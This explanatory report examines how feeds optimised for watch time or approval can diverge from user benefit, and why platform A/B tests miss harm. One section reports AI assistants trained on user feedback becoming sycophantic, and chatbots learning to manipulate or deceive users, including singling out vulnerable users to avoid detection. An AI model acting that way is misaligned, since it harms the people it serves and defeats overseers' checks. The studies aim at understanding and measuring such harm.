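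*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise rejects the idea that every proxy becomes harmful or that more optimisation always makes things worse. It recommends validating a proxy under the optimisation pressure it will actually face. For a feed, that would mean checking whether watch time still tracks value at $x = 0.8$ before moving there, rather than relying on a correlation measured at $x = 0.1$.

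*Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on AI models for legal reasoning, proposes monitoring the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over a moving window of recent outputs. A value near 1 indicates that the proxy still tracks the true reward, and a drift towards zero or below is a warning. In the feed example the warning would be clear, because the correlation is 0.995 for settings between 0 and 0.2 and −0.99 for settings between 0.6 and 1. However, the company would need to measure $V$ regularly, as well as $W$, to compute the correlation.

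## How far do attention and approval differ from what benefits users?

A company can observe what users choose but not how much its feed is worth to them. Economists often infer preferences from choices, an approach known as revealed preference. If a viewer could close YouTube at any moment and keeps watching, the next video is presumably worth more to her than anything else she could do with that time. By this reasoning, a longer session means a happier user, and a company that maximises watch time is serving its users well.

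Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, question this reasoning with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping somebody will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would be a much safer guess. A host who knows only how much the guest has eaten can't tell whether a refill would be welcome.

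### Two selves, one viewer

Kleinberg and his co-authors turn the example into a model of someone browsing a feed of posts or videos. The user has an impulsive self, who reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, who plans ahead. They treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones.

While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth $\bar{v}$ to her on average, but it takes time she could have spent on something worth $W$. After each item, she remains interested with probability $q$. Once her interest ends, further items give her nothing and she still gives up $W$ for each one, so she would like to leave. But each item has a probability $p$ of appealing to the impulsive self, and when it does, she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content.

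The expected number of items watched, $T$, and the expected value to the reflective self, $S$, are

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar{v} - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

provided that $S$ is not negative. If it would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero. The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that she wants, and the second covers the part that she doesn't. The unwanted part adds to $T$ and subtracts from $S$.

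The table uses invented values, with $\bar{v} = 2$ and $W = 1$.

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items watched | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Hardest | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

If a company replaced the starting content with either of the next two kinds, the average session would grow from five items to eight. The user's value would rise from 5 to 8 with one kind and fall to 2 with the other. The company can't tell from session lengths alone which has happened, even if its only aim is to make users happy. If it keeps making the content harder to stop watching, sessions lengthen until the visit is worth nothing to the user, and then she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this may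 be why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

Tempting content can sometimes be better for users. Suppose content with a higher $p$ is also more enjoyable, with $\bar{v} = 2 + 0.8p$, and $q$ stays at 0.8. The reflective self then does best at $p = 0.5$, where she watches six items and gets a value of 6, versus 5 at $p = 0$. Sessions are longest at a $p$ of about 0.9, where she watches between 13 and 14 items and gets no value. The feed of provocative posts in the earlier example followed the same pattern.

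The model makes the simplifying assumptions that items late in a session resemble the early ones and that the reflective self can predict how much a visit will be worth on average. She therefore never chooses visits that would, on average, leave her worse off. As a result, the model explains how a feed can be worth much less to its users than it could be, but not how a platform could leave them worse off than they would have been without it. Explaining that would require another assumption, such as that users misjudge how long they will stay.

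### How much use people would rather avoid

The practical importance of the two selves depends on how much screen time the impulsive one is responsible for. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, estimated this time with a randomised experiment in 2020. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time, so the study didn't rely on their memory. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

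The experiment had two treatments, which the researchers assigned independently. One paid people \$2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, the treated group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. This lasting effect is evidence of habit formation, meaning that using an app today increases the desire to use it later.

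The other treatment let people set daily time limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and people usually couldn't override them immediately. Limits were optional, and people who always used their phones as much as they had planned would have no reason to set one. Yet 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept using them until the final weeks. Over twelve weeks, the option reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants did value the feature, but only modestly. On average, they would give up \$4.20 to keep it for three weeks, or about 20 cents a day.

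Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to estimate from these results what share of use reflects self-control problems. The 22-minute reduction includes only the immediate effect of temptation, but giving in today also strengthens the habit, which increases use tomorrow. With both effects included, the model implies that people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day if they had no self-control problems.

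That figure is less certain than the 22 minutes because it depends on assumptions about how demand responds to incentives and how quickly habits fade. The participants had volunteered, and the surveys helped them choose limits that matched their ideal use, so the limits were probably more effective than a button in a settings menu would be. However, reweighting the sample to resemble the American population raised the estimate. The model also leaves out any effect of one person's use on other people's, which could make the total larger.

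*Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), reports wide variation around the average. Self-control problems accounted for less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. So a company that deducted 31% from everyone's watch time would be wrong about most people. The brief also includes the caveat that the data predate the spread of short-form video and come from adults with an average age of 34, while much of the public debate is about teenagers.

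Participants in the control group underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, or 4%. They had just been reminded of their recent use, so the error may be larger in ordinary life. Still, the small error suggests that most people can predict fairly well how long they will spend on these apps, as the two-selves model assumes, and that knowing this isn't enough to stop them.

### What a feed loses by ranking on engagement

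Engagement ranking can serve people badly even when they have no impulsive self. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always pick the option they value most. A platform shows each user two items at a time, and the user takes one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 to everybody, before some random variation. Niche items are worth a great deal to a small fraction $p$ of users and −1 to everyone else, so their average value is zero. The platform doesn't know who the niche fans are. Engagement is whether the user takes an item, and utility is how much the user gets out of the visit.

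When $p$ is small enough, the policy that maximises engagement is to always show everybody only popular items. Besbes and colleagues compare it with a policy that begins by offering one popular item and one niche item. If the user's choices suggest a taste for niche items, the platform continues with mixed pairs. Otherwise, it goes back to popular ones. The results depend on a discount factor, which is the weight given to the next visit relative to this one. At 0.99, the mixed policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by 53.4%. For a platform that cared only about the present visit, the mixed policy would lower engagement by 10.6% and raise average utility by 29.3%.

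Little is lost because the experiment is short. A user with no taste for niche items picks one only about 9% of the time, so the platform usually stops testing that user after a single mixed pair. The gain is large because the model assumes that a fan values each niche item at $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the share of users who are fans. If one user in a thousand is a fan, that value is 999. Finding the fans adds almost nothing to average engagement, because they already took something on 84% of visits and can't go above 100%. But it adds nearly one unit to average utility, which was about 1.86 under the popular-only policy.

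The 53% is therefore an average over a tiny minority who gain enormously and a large majority who gain nothing. If the one fan in a thousand valued niche items at 5 instead of 999, average utility would rise by less than 0.2%. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations in which the platform didn't know how tastes varied. An initial period of mixed recommendations again reduced engagement only slightly, and it raised utility substantially when a taste for niche items was rare but strong. They leave out boredom and changing tastes. The model shows that a measure of whether people engage can barely change even when the benefit they get changes a lot. It doesn't show how often real feeds miss chances to increase that benefit with little loss of engagement.

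Besbes and colleagues take the supply of items as fixed. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let creators respond to the ranking. Each of two or more creators makes one item and chooses how much effort to put into quality and how much into gaming tricks, such as a sensational headline. Both raise engagement, and tricks are the cheaper way to do it. In the simplest version of the model, engagement $M$ and the user's utility $u$ are

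$$M = \text{quality} + \text{tricks}, \qquad u = \text{quality} - \frac{\text{tricks}}{t} + \alpha$$

where $t$ is the user's tolerance for tricks and $\alpha$ is what an item is worth if its creator makes no effort at all. The platform recommends the item with the highest engagement score among those that the user is willing to consume, which means those with a utility of at least zero. Creators gain only by being recommended, and they settle into an equilibrium in which none of them can do better by changing strategy alone.

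Suppose tricks take no effort, all users have $t = 1$, and $\alpha = 1$. A creator whose item has a quality of 0.5 can add up to 1.5 units of tricks before users refuse it. A creator who added less would have a lower engagement score and could lose the recommendation to a rival. Each creator therefore adds the full 1.5 units, which leaves users with a utility of zero. If the platform instead picked at random among acceptable items, neither quality nor tricks would improve a creator's chances. Creators would add neither, and users would get plain items with a utility of 1.

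Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking leaves users worse off than random recommendations when all users are alike and effortless content has positive value. When effortless content is worth zero or less, both methods give users nothing. With two types of user, either method can be better for users. Engagement ranking can beat random recommendations if the two types have fairly similar tolerance for tricks, because a creator competing for the less tolerant users may also provide some benefit to the others. The proof that engagement ranking is worse than chance therefore applies to a uniform audience, which no large platform has.

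Even a ranking that is worse than random never leaves users in this model worse off than they would be without the platform, because they judge each item accurately before consuming it and refuse anything that would make them worse off. They do lose the benefit that a better ranking would have given them. The model doesn't cover readers who can be fooled by a headline.

In the theory, making tricks take more effort can lower the average quality of what people consume, because creators still have to match their rivals' engagement and have less effort left for quality. The theory also predicts that items with more tricks will tend to have higher quality, since users wouldn't otherwise accept them. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in survey data from 1,730 participants about tweets, using the anger readers perceived in a tweet to measure tricks and its number of likes to measure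 quality. The rank correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed. However, likes are also a form of engagement, so angry tweets might get more of them without being better.

### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked people directly whether they wanted what the ranking had selected. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States, who installed a browser extension. For each user, the extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

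Users rated engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher than chronological ones overall, by 0.06 SD, but rated engagement-ranked political tweets 0.18 SD lower than chronological political tweets. They also judged the writers of engagement-ranked tweets to be angrier, by 0.47 SD across all tweets and 0.75 SD across political ones. Earlier work had found that angry posts get more engagement, but that could have been because people follow angry accounts. Here the chronological feed came from the accounts each user had chosen to follow, so those choices alone can't explain the difference in anger.

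Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the service than the chronological one. Milli and colleagues conclude that the engagement-based ranking matches people's behaviour better than their stated preferences, particularly in politics. Their data contain little evidence of this gap outside politics. The engagement-based feed's rating was 0.06 SD higher, which favours the platform but is a small improvement for so much engineering.

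They then simulated a third feed using the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see out of roughly twenty. It contained less anger and partisan material than the engagement-ranked feed, but most of that reduction came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and tweets hostile to the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. People can sincerely approve of a feed that flatters their side, so stated preferences are also an incomplete proxy for what benefits them, and an even less complete one for what benefits everybody else.

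The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the engagement ranking had picked about half the tweets available for the simulated feed. The study also measured reactions to one tweet at a time, immediately after reading. The evidence is mixed on whether such reactions add up to lasting hostility.

Rating items one by one can miss a problem that comes from their combination. In Rand and Hendrix's *Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms* (2025), Cristiana Firullo, a doctoral student at Cornell University, recalls that while she was struggling with an eating disorder, Instagram kept showing her videos about exercise and healthy recipes, even when she had opened it for entertainment. No single recipe was objectionable, and a survey about any one of them might have come back positive. Firullo hypothesizes that obsessive users give a ranking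 system an especially strong signal, which it cannot distinguish from enjoyment, and that it responds with more of the same. One person's experience can't show how common this pattern is.

### The case for trusting users' choices

Defenders of ranked feeds can point out that people choose these products, return to them daily and often stay longer when the feed is ranked. Twitter users in 2023 could switch to the chronological feed. In the survey behind the digital addiction experiment, about 42% of participants didn't want to change the time they spent on their phones. Most thought their phones made their lives better, while 19% thought they made their lives worse.

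Personalised ranking can also benefit users. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who found that personalised rankings gave consumers substantial gains over a uniform bestseller list, though some people gained much more than others. Recommending a sofa is easier than recommending an evening's videos, because a shopper has less reason to regret looking at one more sofa. But the experiment suggests that users would also lose some benefit if a feed were not personalised.

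Allcott and colleagues accept much of this argument. In the 2026 brief, they estimate the loss from overuse at about \$4.62 per person over three weeks, or \$20.3 billion a year across 254 million American users. They compare this with estimates that a single platform gives Americans between \$50 billion and more than \$300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Somebody can use Instagram an hour a day more than she would like and still be much better off with it than without it.

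Estimates of consumer surplus usually come from choices, such as how much money people would accept to give up an app for a month. People who have a strong habit or whose friends all use the app will ask for more money, whether or not the app makes them happier. Large estimates therefore can't settle whether choices reveal benefit.

The disagreement is partly about whether to give priority to what people want when they plan ahead or what they want in the moment. Kleinberg and colleagues favor the plan, and so in effect do Allcott and colleagues. But a person who resolves on Sunday to watch less television may be underrating how much she will need to relax on Wednesday. If so, some of the 31% is ordinary leisure that people feel guilty about. Measures of well-being offer only limited help in settling this. Paying people to cut their use raised an index of well-being by 0.09 SD, mostly through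 better concentration, and had no statistically significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Still, setting a limit is also a choice, so anyone who trusts people's choices has to explain why so many chose to restrict themselves.

### When a thumbs-up replaces watch time

AI assistants such as ChatGPT have a similar problem. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The scores can draw on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Unlike watch time, a thumbs-up is a deliberate judgment, but users normally give it within seconds of reading an answer, before they have acted on the advice or checked whether it is true.

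In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model that most ChatGPT users had, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they said. OpenAI withdrew the update after three or four days. The usual term in AI research for telling users what they want to hear is sycophancy. In a post that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

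The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Before the launch, the standard evaluations and an A/B test with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. OpenAI's account is plausible but unverified, since outsiders can't rerun the training without the thumbs-up data. It does show that users in an A/B test approved of a product that the company itself later judged harmful enough to withdraw.

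In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, played by another language model, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The chatbots learned to manipulate or deceive users when doing so earned better feedback, for example by encouraging a user's harmful habit. When only 2% of the simulated users responded well to manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise those users and behaved acceptably with the rest. A company that checked average behaviour, or a random sample of a few dozen conversations, could easily miss this. Adding safety training or filtering the training data with another model helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that this kind of training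 can produce manipulation, but not how often it has done so in commercial products.

Real people seem to reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

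People who received the sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic chatbot therefore did better on every measure a company would ordinarily collect, despite making reconciliation less likely. The experiments recorded intentions soon after the conversation, so they can't show whether participants went on to lose friends. Some participants may also have been right not to apologise.

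In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, the assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In some of these, the assistant confirmed a user's persecution story or wrote an entire personal message that the user seemed ready to send unchanged. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion than to the others.

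This correlation covers only conversations that users chose to rate, and people may be more likely to click thumbs-up in an emotional conversation than in one about a spreadsheet. It is therefore weaker evidence than an experiment that something about the distortion itself pleases people. But it comes from ordinary use rather than a laboratory, and it agrees with what Cheng and colleagues found when they assigned flattery at random.

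### What figures on distress count

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI announced that month that it had 800 million weekly users, so the first figure corresponds to about 1.2 million people a week.

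These figures measure how common distress is among users, not how much of it ChatGPT caused. Among 800 million people, many would be suicidal in any given week even if ChatGPT did not exist, and some of them would look for someone or something to talk to.

Two chatbots could have the same rate of users expressing suicidal intent even if one helps people and the other endangers them. Suppose each has a million weekly users, of whom 1,500 express suicidal intent, so both companies publish a figure of 0.15%. On the first, all 1,500 were already suicidal when they arrived, and the chatbot persuades 200 of them to call a friend or a doctor. On the second, 1,000 were already suicidal, and the chatbot's answers made the other 500 suicidal.

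A change in the figure is also ambiguous. If a chatbot ends every conversation that mentions suicide, users may stop mentioning it, and the published share will fall even though nobody is safer. The share may also rise because a chatbot responds well and more people in distress confide in it. The figure also depends on the software that flags the conversations. OpenAI cautioned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the numbers considerably. For example, if the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand users who had no such conversations, a true rate of 0.05% would appear as about 0.15%.

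Prevalence figures are still useful for deciding how many crisis specialists to consult or which responses to test first, but they cover only harm that looks like distress. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, some participants enjoyed the conversation and came away surer of themselves and less inclined to apologise. A search for signs of distress would have missed all of them.

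## Why do ordinary platform experiments miss harm?

Platforms already run randomised experiments on a scale that few scientists can match. Those with over ten million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. A feature that makes people anxious or hostile can still easily pass a typical test, even if everyone involved runs it honestly.

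### From random assignment to launch

*Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft run these tests. Suppose an engineer wants videos to start playing as soon as a user scrolls to them. She sets up the test in a web browser, and software randomly assigns a small percentage of users to the new design. New scorecards appear about every 15 minutes. The early ones can't detect the effect she hopes for, but they can reveal serious problems, and the software automatically stops the test if a key metric gets much worse. If nothing has broken after several hours, the software extends the feature to more users.

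The software also checks the random assignment. In one example, a test designed to split users equally puts 821,588 people in one group and 815,482 in the other. A gap this large would occur by chance only about twice in a million tests, so the system rejects the result.

The final scorecard usually covers one or two weeks and contains more than a thousand metrics. A team can nearly always find one that went up, so the company agrees in advance to judge the test by one or a few metrics, called the overall evaluation criterion, which often include visits per user. Managers then decide whether to launch, and according to Sigerson and colleagues, they also consider costs and benefits that the metrics don't capture.

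Kohavi and colleagues give page views, clicks, revenue, subscriptions, loading times and crashes as examples of the metrics. If autoplay makes people sleep less without changing any of these within two weeks, the scorecard won't show the lost sleep.

### How many people a test needs

A company could add a question about anxiety to the scorecard. How many answers it would need depends on the size of the effect and on how often the company is willing to be wrong. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when a change has no effect (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size (the power). To meet both standards, the effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the estimate. With $n$ people in each group, the standard error is $\sqrt{2/n}$ SD. For an effect of $d$ SD, this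 gives

$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

For events that either happen to a person or don't, with probability $p_1$ under the old design and $p_2$ under the new one, the equivalent formula is

$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

| Change to detect | People per group | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD in an anxiety score | 6,300 | Survey answers |
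| 0.02 SD in an anxiety score | 39,000 | Survey answers |
| 0.01 SD in watch time | 157,000 | Server logs |
| 10% rise in an event that strikes 10 in 100,000 people a year | 16 million, for a year | Medical or other outside records |

The watch-time test needs more people than either survey, but it is by far the easiest to run. The platform already logs every user's watch time, while somebody has to collect each answer about anxiety. At Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft's search engine Bing, a test commonly includes over a million users. With a million in each group, a company can detect a change in watch time of 0.004 SD.

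Increases in rare events are much harder to detect. Suppose the event in the last row is a particular kind of hospital admission. In a test with a million people in each group, we would expect about 100 admissions a year under the old design and 110 under the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a two-week test, the expected numbers are 3.8 and 4.2. Yet across a billion users, the same 10% rise means 10,000 more admissions every year. The platform would also need hospital records, which it doesn't normally have.

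An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If a feature raises anxiety by 0.5 SD in 4% of users and does nothing to the rest, the average effect is 0.02 SD, and detecting it takes 39,000 answers per group. If the company could identify the vulnerable 4% in advance, it would need only 63 of them in each group. Scorecards break results down by segment, but the examples Kohavi and colleagues give are browser versions and countries, which wouldn't identify people recovering from an eating disorder, for example.

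Testing each change separately can also miss small harms that add up across launches. Suppose a company launches twenty changes in a year, each of which raises anxiety by 0.005 SD. Detecting any one of these effects would take about 628,000 answers per group. If the effects add, they total 0.1 SD, and comparing the old product with the new one could detect that with about 1,600 answers per group.

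### Answers that never arrive

A large study at Facebook shows how much less information a survey answer provides than a log entry. Since 2013 the company has randomly assigned some new accounts (0.5% of all users at the time of the study) to a group that sees almost no ads. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues offered money in 2022 to users from this group and to users who saw ads as usual if they would give up Facebook for a month. Each user could accept or refuse one randomly chosen amount, and the researchers carried out a random 2% of the choices. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, Facebook's owner.

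Brynjolfsson and colleagues collected 53,166 answers. The median user wanted \$31.95 a month to quit Facebook in the group without advertisements and \$31.04 in the group with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 10% or more, and its data were consistent with advertisements causing anything from a loss to users of \$3.06 a month to a gain of \$1.25. The difference in the logs was much clearer. Users with advertisements had spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the week before the survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that advertisements may have drawn people away to other sites, and conclude that time spent is probably a poor measure of how advertisements affect users' welfare.

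Non-response can also bias survey results. Suppose a design makes 2% of users a full SD more anxious, and those users stop opening the app. The true average effect is 0.02 SD, but an in-app survey will reach only the other 98% and find no effect, no matter how many of them reply. According to Sigerson and colleagues, short tests tend to include too many very active users and can leave out anyone who doesn't open the app during the test. A company that wanted to find this harm would have to follow up with people who had left, and those people have little reason to answer.

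### What happens when everyone's feed changes

An A/B test changes the feed of only some users, while a launch changes everyone's. Suppose a new ranking makes a user 1 point angrier because of what it shows her. It also leads the people she follows to write angrier posts if they have the new ranking. Reading those posts makes her angrier by up to 4 more points, in proportion to the share of those people who have it. In a test on 1% of users, people with the new ranking become 1.04 points angrier on average, and people with the old ranking become 0.04 points angrier because they read some of the same posts. The test finds a difference of 1 point, but after launch everyone is 5 points angrier.

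Adding more randomly chosen users to the test doesn't fix this, because the comparison group still shares a network with the treated group. Creators also have little reason to change their videos for a ranking that only 1% of viewers see, so an effect that depends on those changes may not begin until launch.

A better design would assign whole schools or towns to one version, so that most of a person's friends have the same feed. But pupils in the same school tend to resemble one another, so each additional pupil adds less information. In schools of 500 pupils, a correlation of only 0.02 between schoolmates multiplies the required sample by about 11. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD would then take about 69,000 pupils, or about 140 schools, in each group.

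In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked people about a change for everyone without actually making it. They recruited American college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users for the main analysis, and asked them to put a price on three situations. The researchers promised to carry out some of the choices, which gave students a reason to answer honestly.

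| Situation, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting while everyone else stays | Wants \$55 | Wants \$47 |
| Quitting when other participating students have also been asked to quit for money | Wants \$39 | Wants \$37 |
| Everyone taking part at the university quits, including the student | Would pay \$24 | Would pay \$6 |

On average, users wanted money to leave alone but would pay to have everyone leave together, although only about 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users would pay for a collective exit. *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports that the average amount students would pay for everyone to leave TikTok rises from \$24 to \$43 when it includes students who didn't use the app. Students most often cited the fear of missing out as their reason for using something they wished did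 not exist.

Bursztyn and colleagues explain the reversal with a simple model. Let $u(1,X)$ be a student's welfare when she and a share $X$ of other students use TikTok, and $u(0,X)$ her welfare when they use it and she doesn't. The price of quitting alone measures $u(1,X) - u(0,X)$. The value of TikTok's existence to her is $u(1,X) - u(0,0)$, her welfare now minus her welfare if nobody had it. If being left out is unpleasant, the first quantity is larger. The two averages are \$55 and −\$24, so if both are right, the average cost of being the one student without the app is \$79.

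An experiment that pays a few people to quit TikTok compares users with people who have lost the app while their friends still have it. Part of the benefit it attributes to TikTok is therefore relief from a harm that TikTok created.

The figures are less certain than the direction of the reversal. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to a deactivation, and those who refused seemed to like the platforms more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The collective exit would also go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up. Instagram participants put the chance of that at about 45%, which seems high, since the recruiting company's panel included on average only 7% of undergraduates at the sampled colleges. But students who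 thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence.

Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment on navigation apps such as Google Maps to check whether students who dislike technology companies in general would give similar answers about any app. Students valued navigation apps less when everyone would lose them, but the value stayed clearly positive. The study measures what students would pay, so it can't show whether leaving a platform together would improve their mental health.

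### When the effect arrives after the test ends

Typical tests last between three days and three months. Sigerson and colleagues report that most workshop participants didn't see this short length as a serious problem for finding the direction of an effect, because a change that looks good early usually looks good later too. In 200 Netflix tests, for example, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time.

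Changes to the quality of content are one of the exceptions. Facebook removed some of its ranking penalties for low-quality material, including clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and were shown about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw the reverse pattern when it demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, probably in the change Goodrow described. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. A three-week test would have counted against the change. The exceptions may be rare, but they involve the kind of material that worries critics of ranked feeds.

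Google developed a way to measure slow effects while studying how users learn to ignore ads. A page with more ads earns more at first, but people who see many poor ones gradually stop looking at them. Suppose a company shows 10% more ads and revenue rises by 10%, but users eventually become 12% less likely to click on each ad. Revenue ends up about 3% below where it started ($1.10 \times 0.88 = 0.968$).

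What users have learned is hard to separate from the immediate effect of the new page, which is larger and varies with the season and with other changes to the site. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, solved this by showing both groups the same page at the end of the test. If people who saw more advertisements for three months still click less often on that page than the other group, the earlier exposure must have changed their habits.

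This method gives no result until the test is over, so they added a comparison that works during the test. Each day, they showed the new page to a fresh random sample of the people who normally saw the old one. Both this sample and the long-term group saw the new page that day, so any difference in clicking came from the long-term group's earlier weeks with it. In ten such studies, the difference grew quickly at first and then levelled off. Google used the results to justify cutting the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which it reports was good for users and for the business.

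The same design could test whether a feed has lasting effects on people. A company could leave two groups on different rankings for a year, move everyone to the same ranking, and then compare their anxiety or their hostility towards political opponents.

Long-running groups have limits too. Each study takes about three months, which left Hohnhold and colleagues with so few results that they described having "extremely small data at Google". Because the tests assign users, they also can't show how advertisers react. Spillovers affect long tests as well as short ones, because a user kept on an old feed for a year still reads posts that other people have written for the new one. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring platforms to run such comparisons for at least twelve months.

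### Predicting late harm from early signals

Waiting a year for each result would greatly slow a company down, so companies look for surrogate outcomes, which are early measurements that predict later ones. If time on the app after midnight this week reliably predicted depression next year, a company could detect the risk with a two-week test.

Correlation with the later outcome isn't enough. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition, which in its simplest form is

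$$P(Y \mid S, A) = P(Y \mid S)$$

Here $A$ is the version of the product a person received, $S$ is the early measurement and $Y$ is the later outcome. The condition requires that, once a person's early measurement is known, knowing which version they received does not help predict their later outcome. It fails if the new version affects the later outcome in a way the early measurement doesn't capture.

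Medicine has a well-known example of such a failure. Heart-attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are at greater risk of sudden death, and in the 1980s many doctors gave them drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991) explains that the trial randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the surrogate had improved in every participant. Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Having fewer extra beats indicated lower risk in untreated patients, but not when the drug had caused the reduction.

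A platform could make a similar mistake if it hid the report button in a menu and then concluded from the drop in complaints that users were less distressed.

Using several early measurements makes Prentice's condition more plausible, because they can capture more of the ways a change might affect the later outcome. Athey and colleagues developed a way to combine them called the surrogate index. A company uses past data to learn how the early measurements together predict the later outcome. It then predicts that outcome for both groups in a new test and compares the average predictions.

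Suppose that in past data, each extra day of use in a user's first week is associated with a chance of still using the app six months later that is 5 percentage points higher, and each extra finished video with a chance that is 0.5 points higher. If a new design adds 0.2 days of use and one finished video per person, the index predicts that this chance will rise by 1.5 points ($5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1$).

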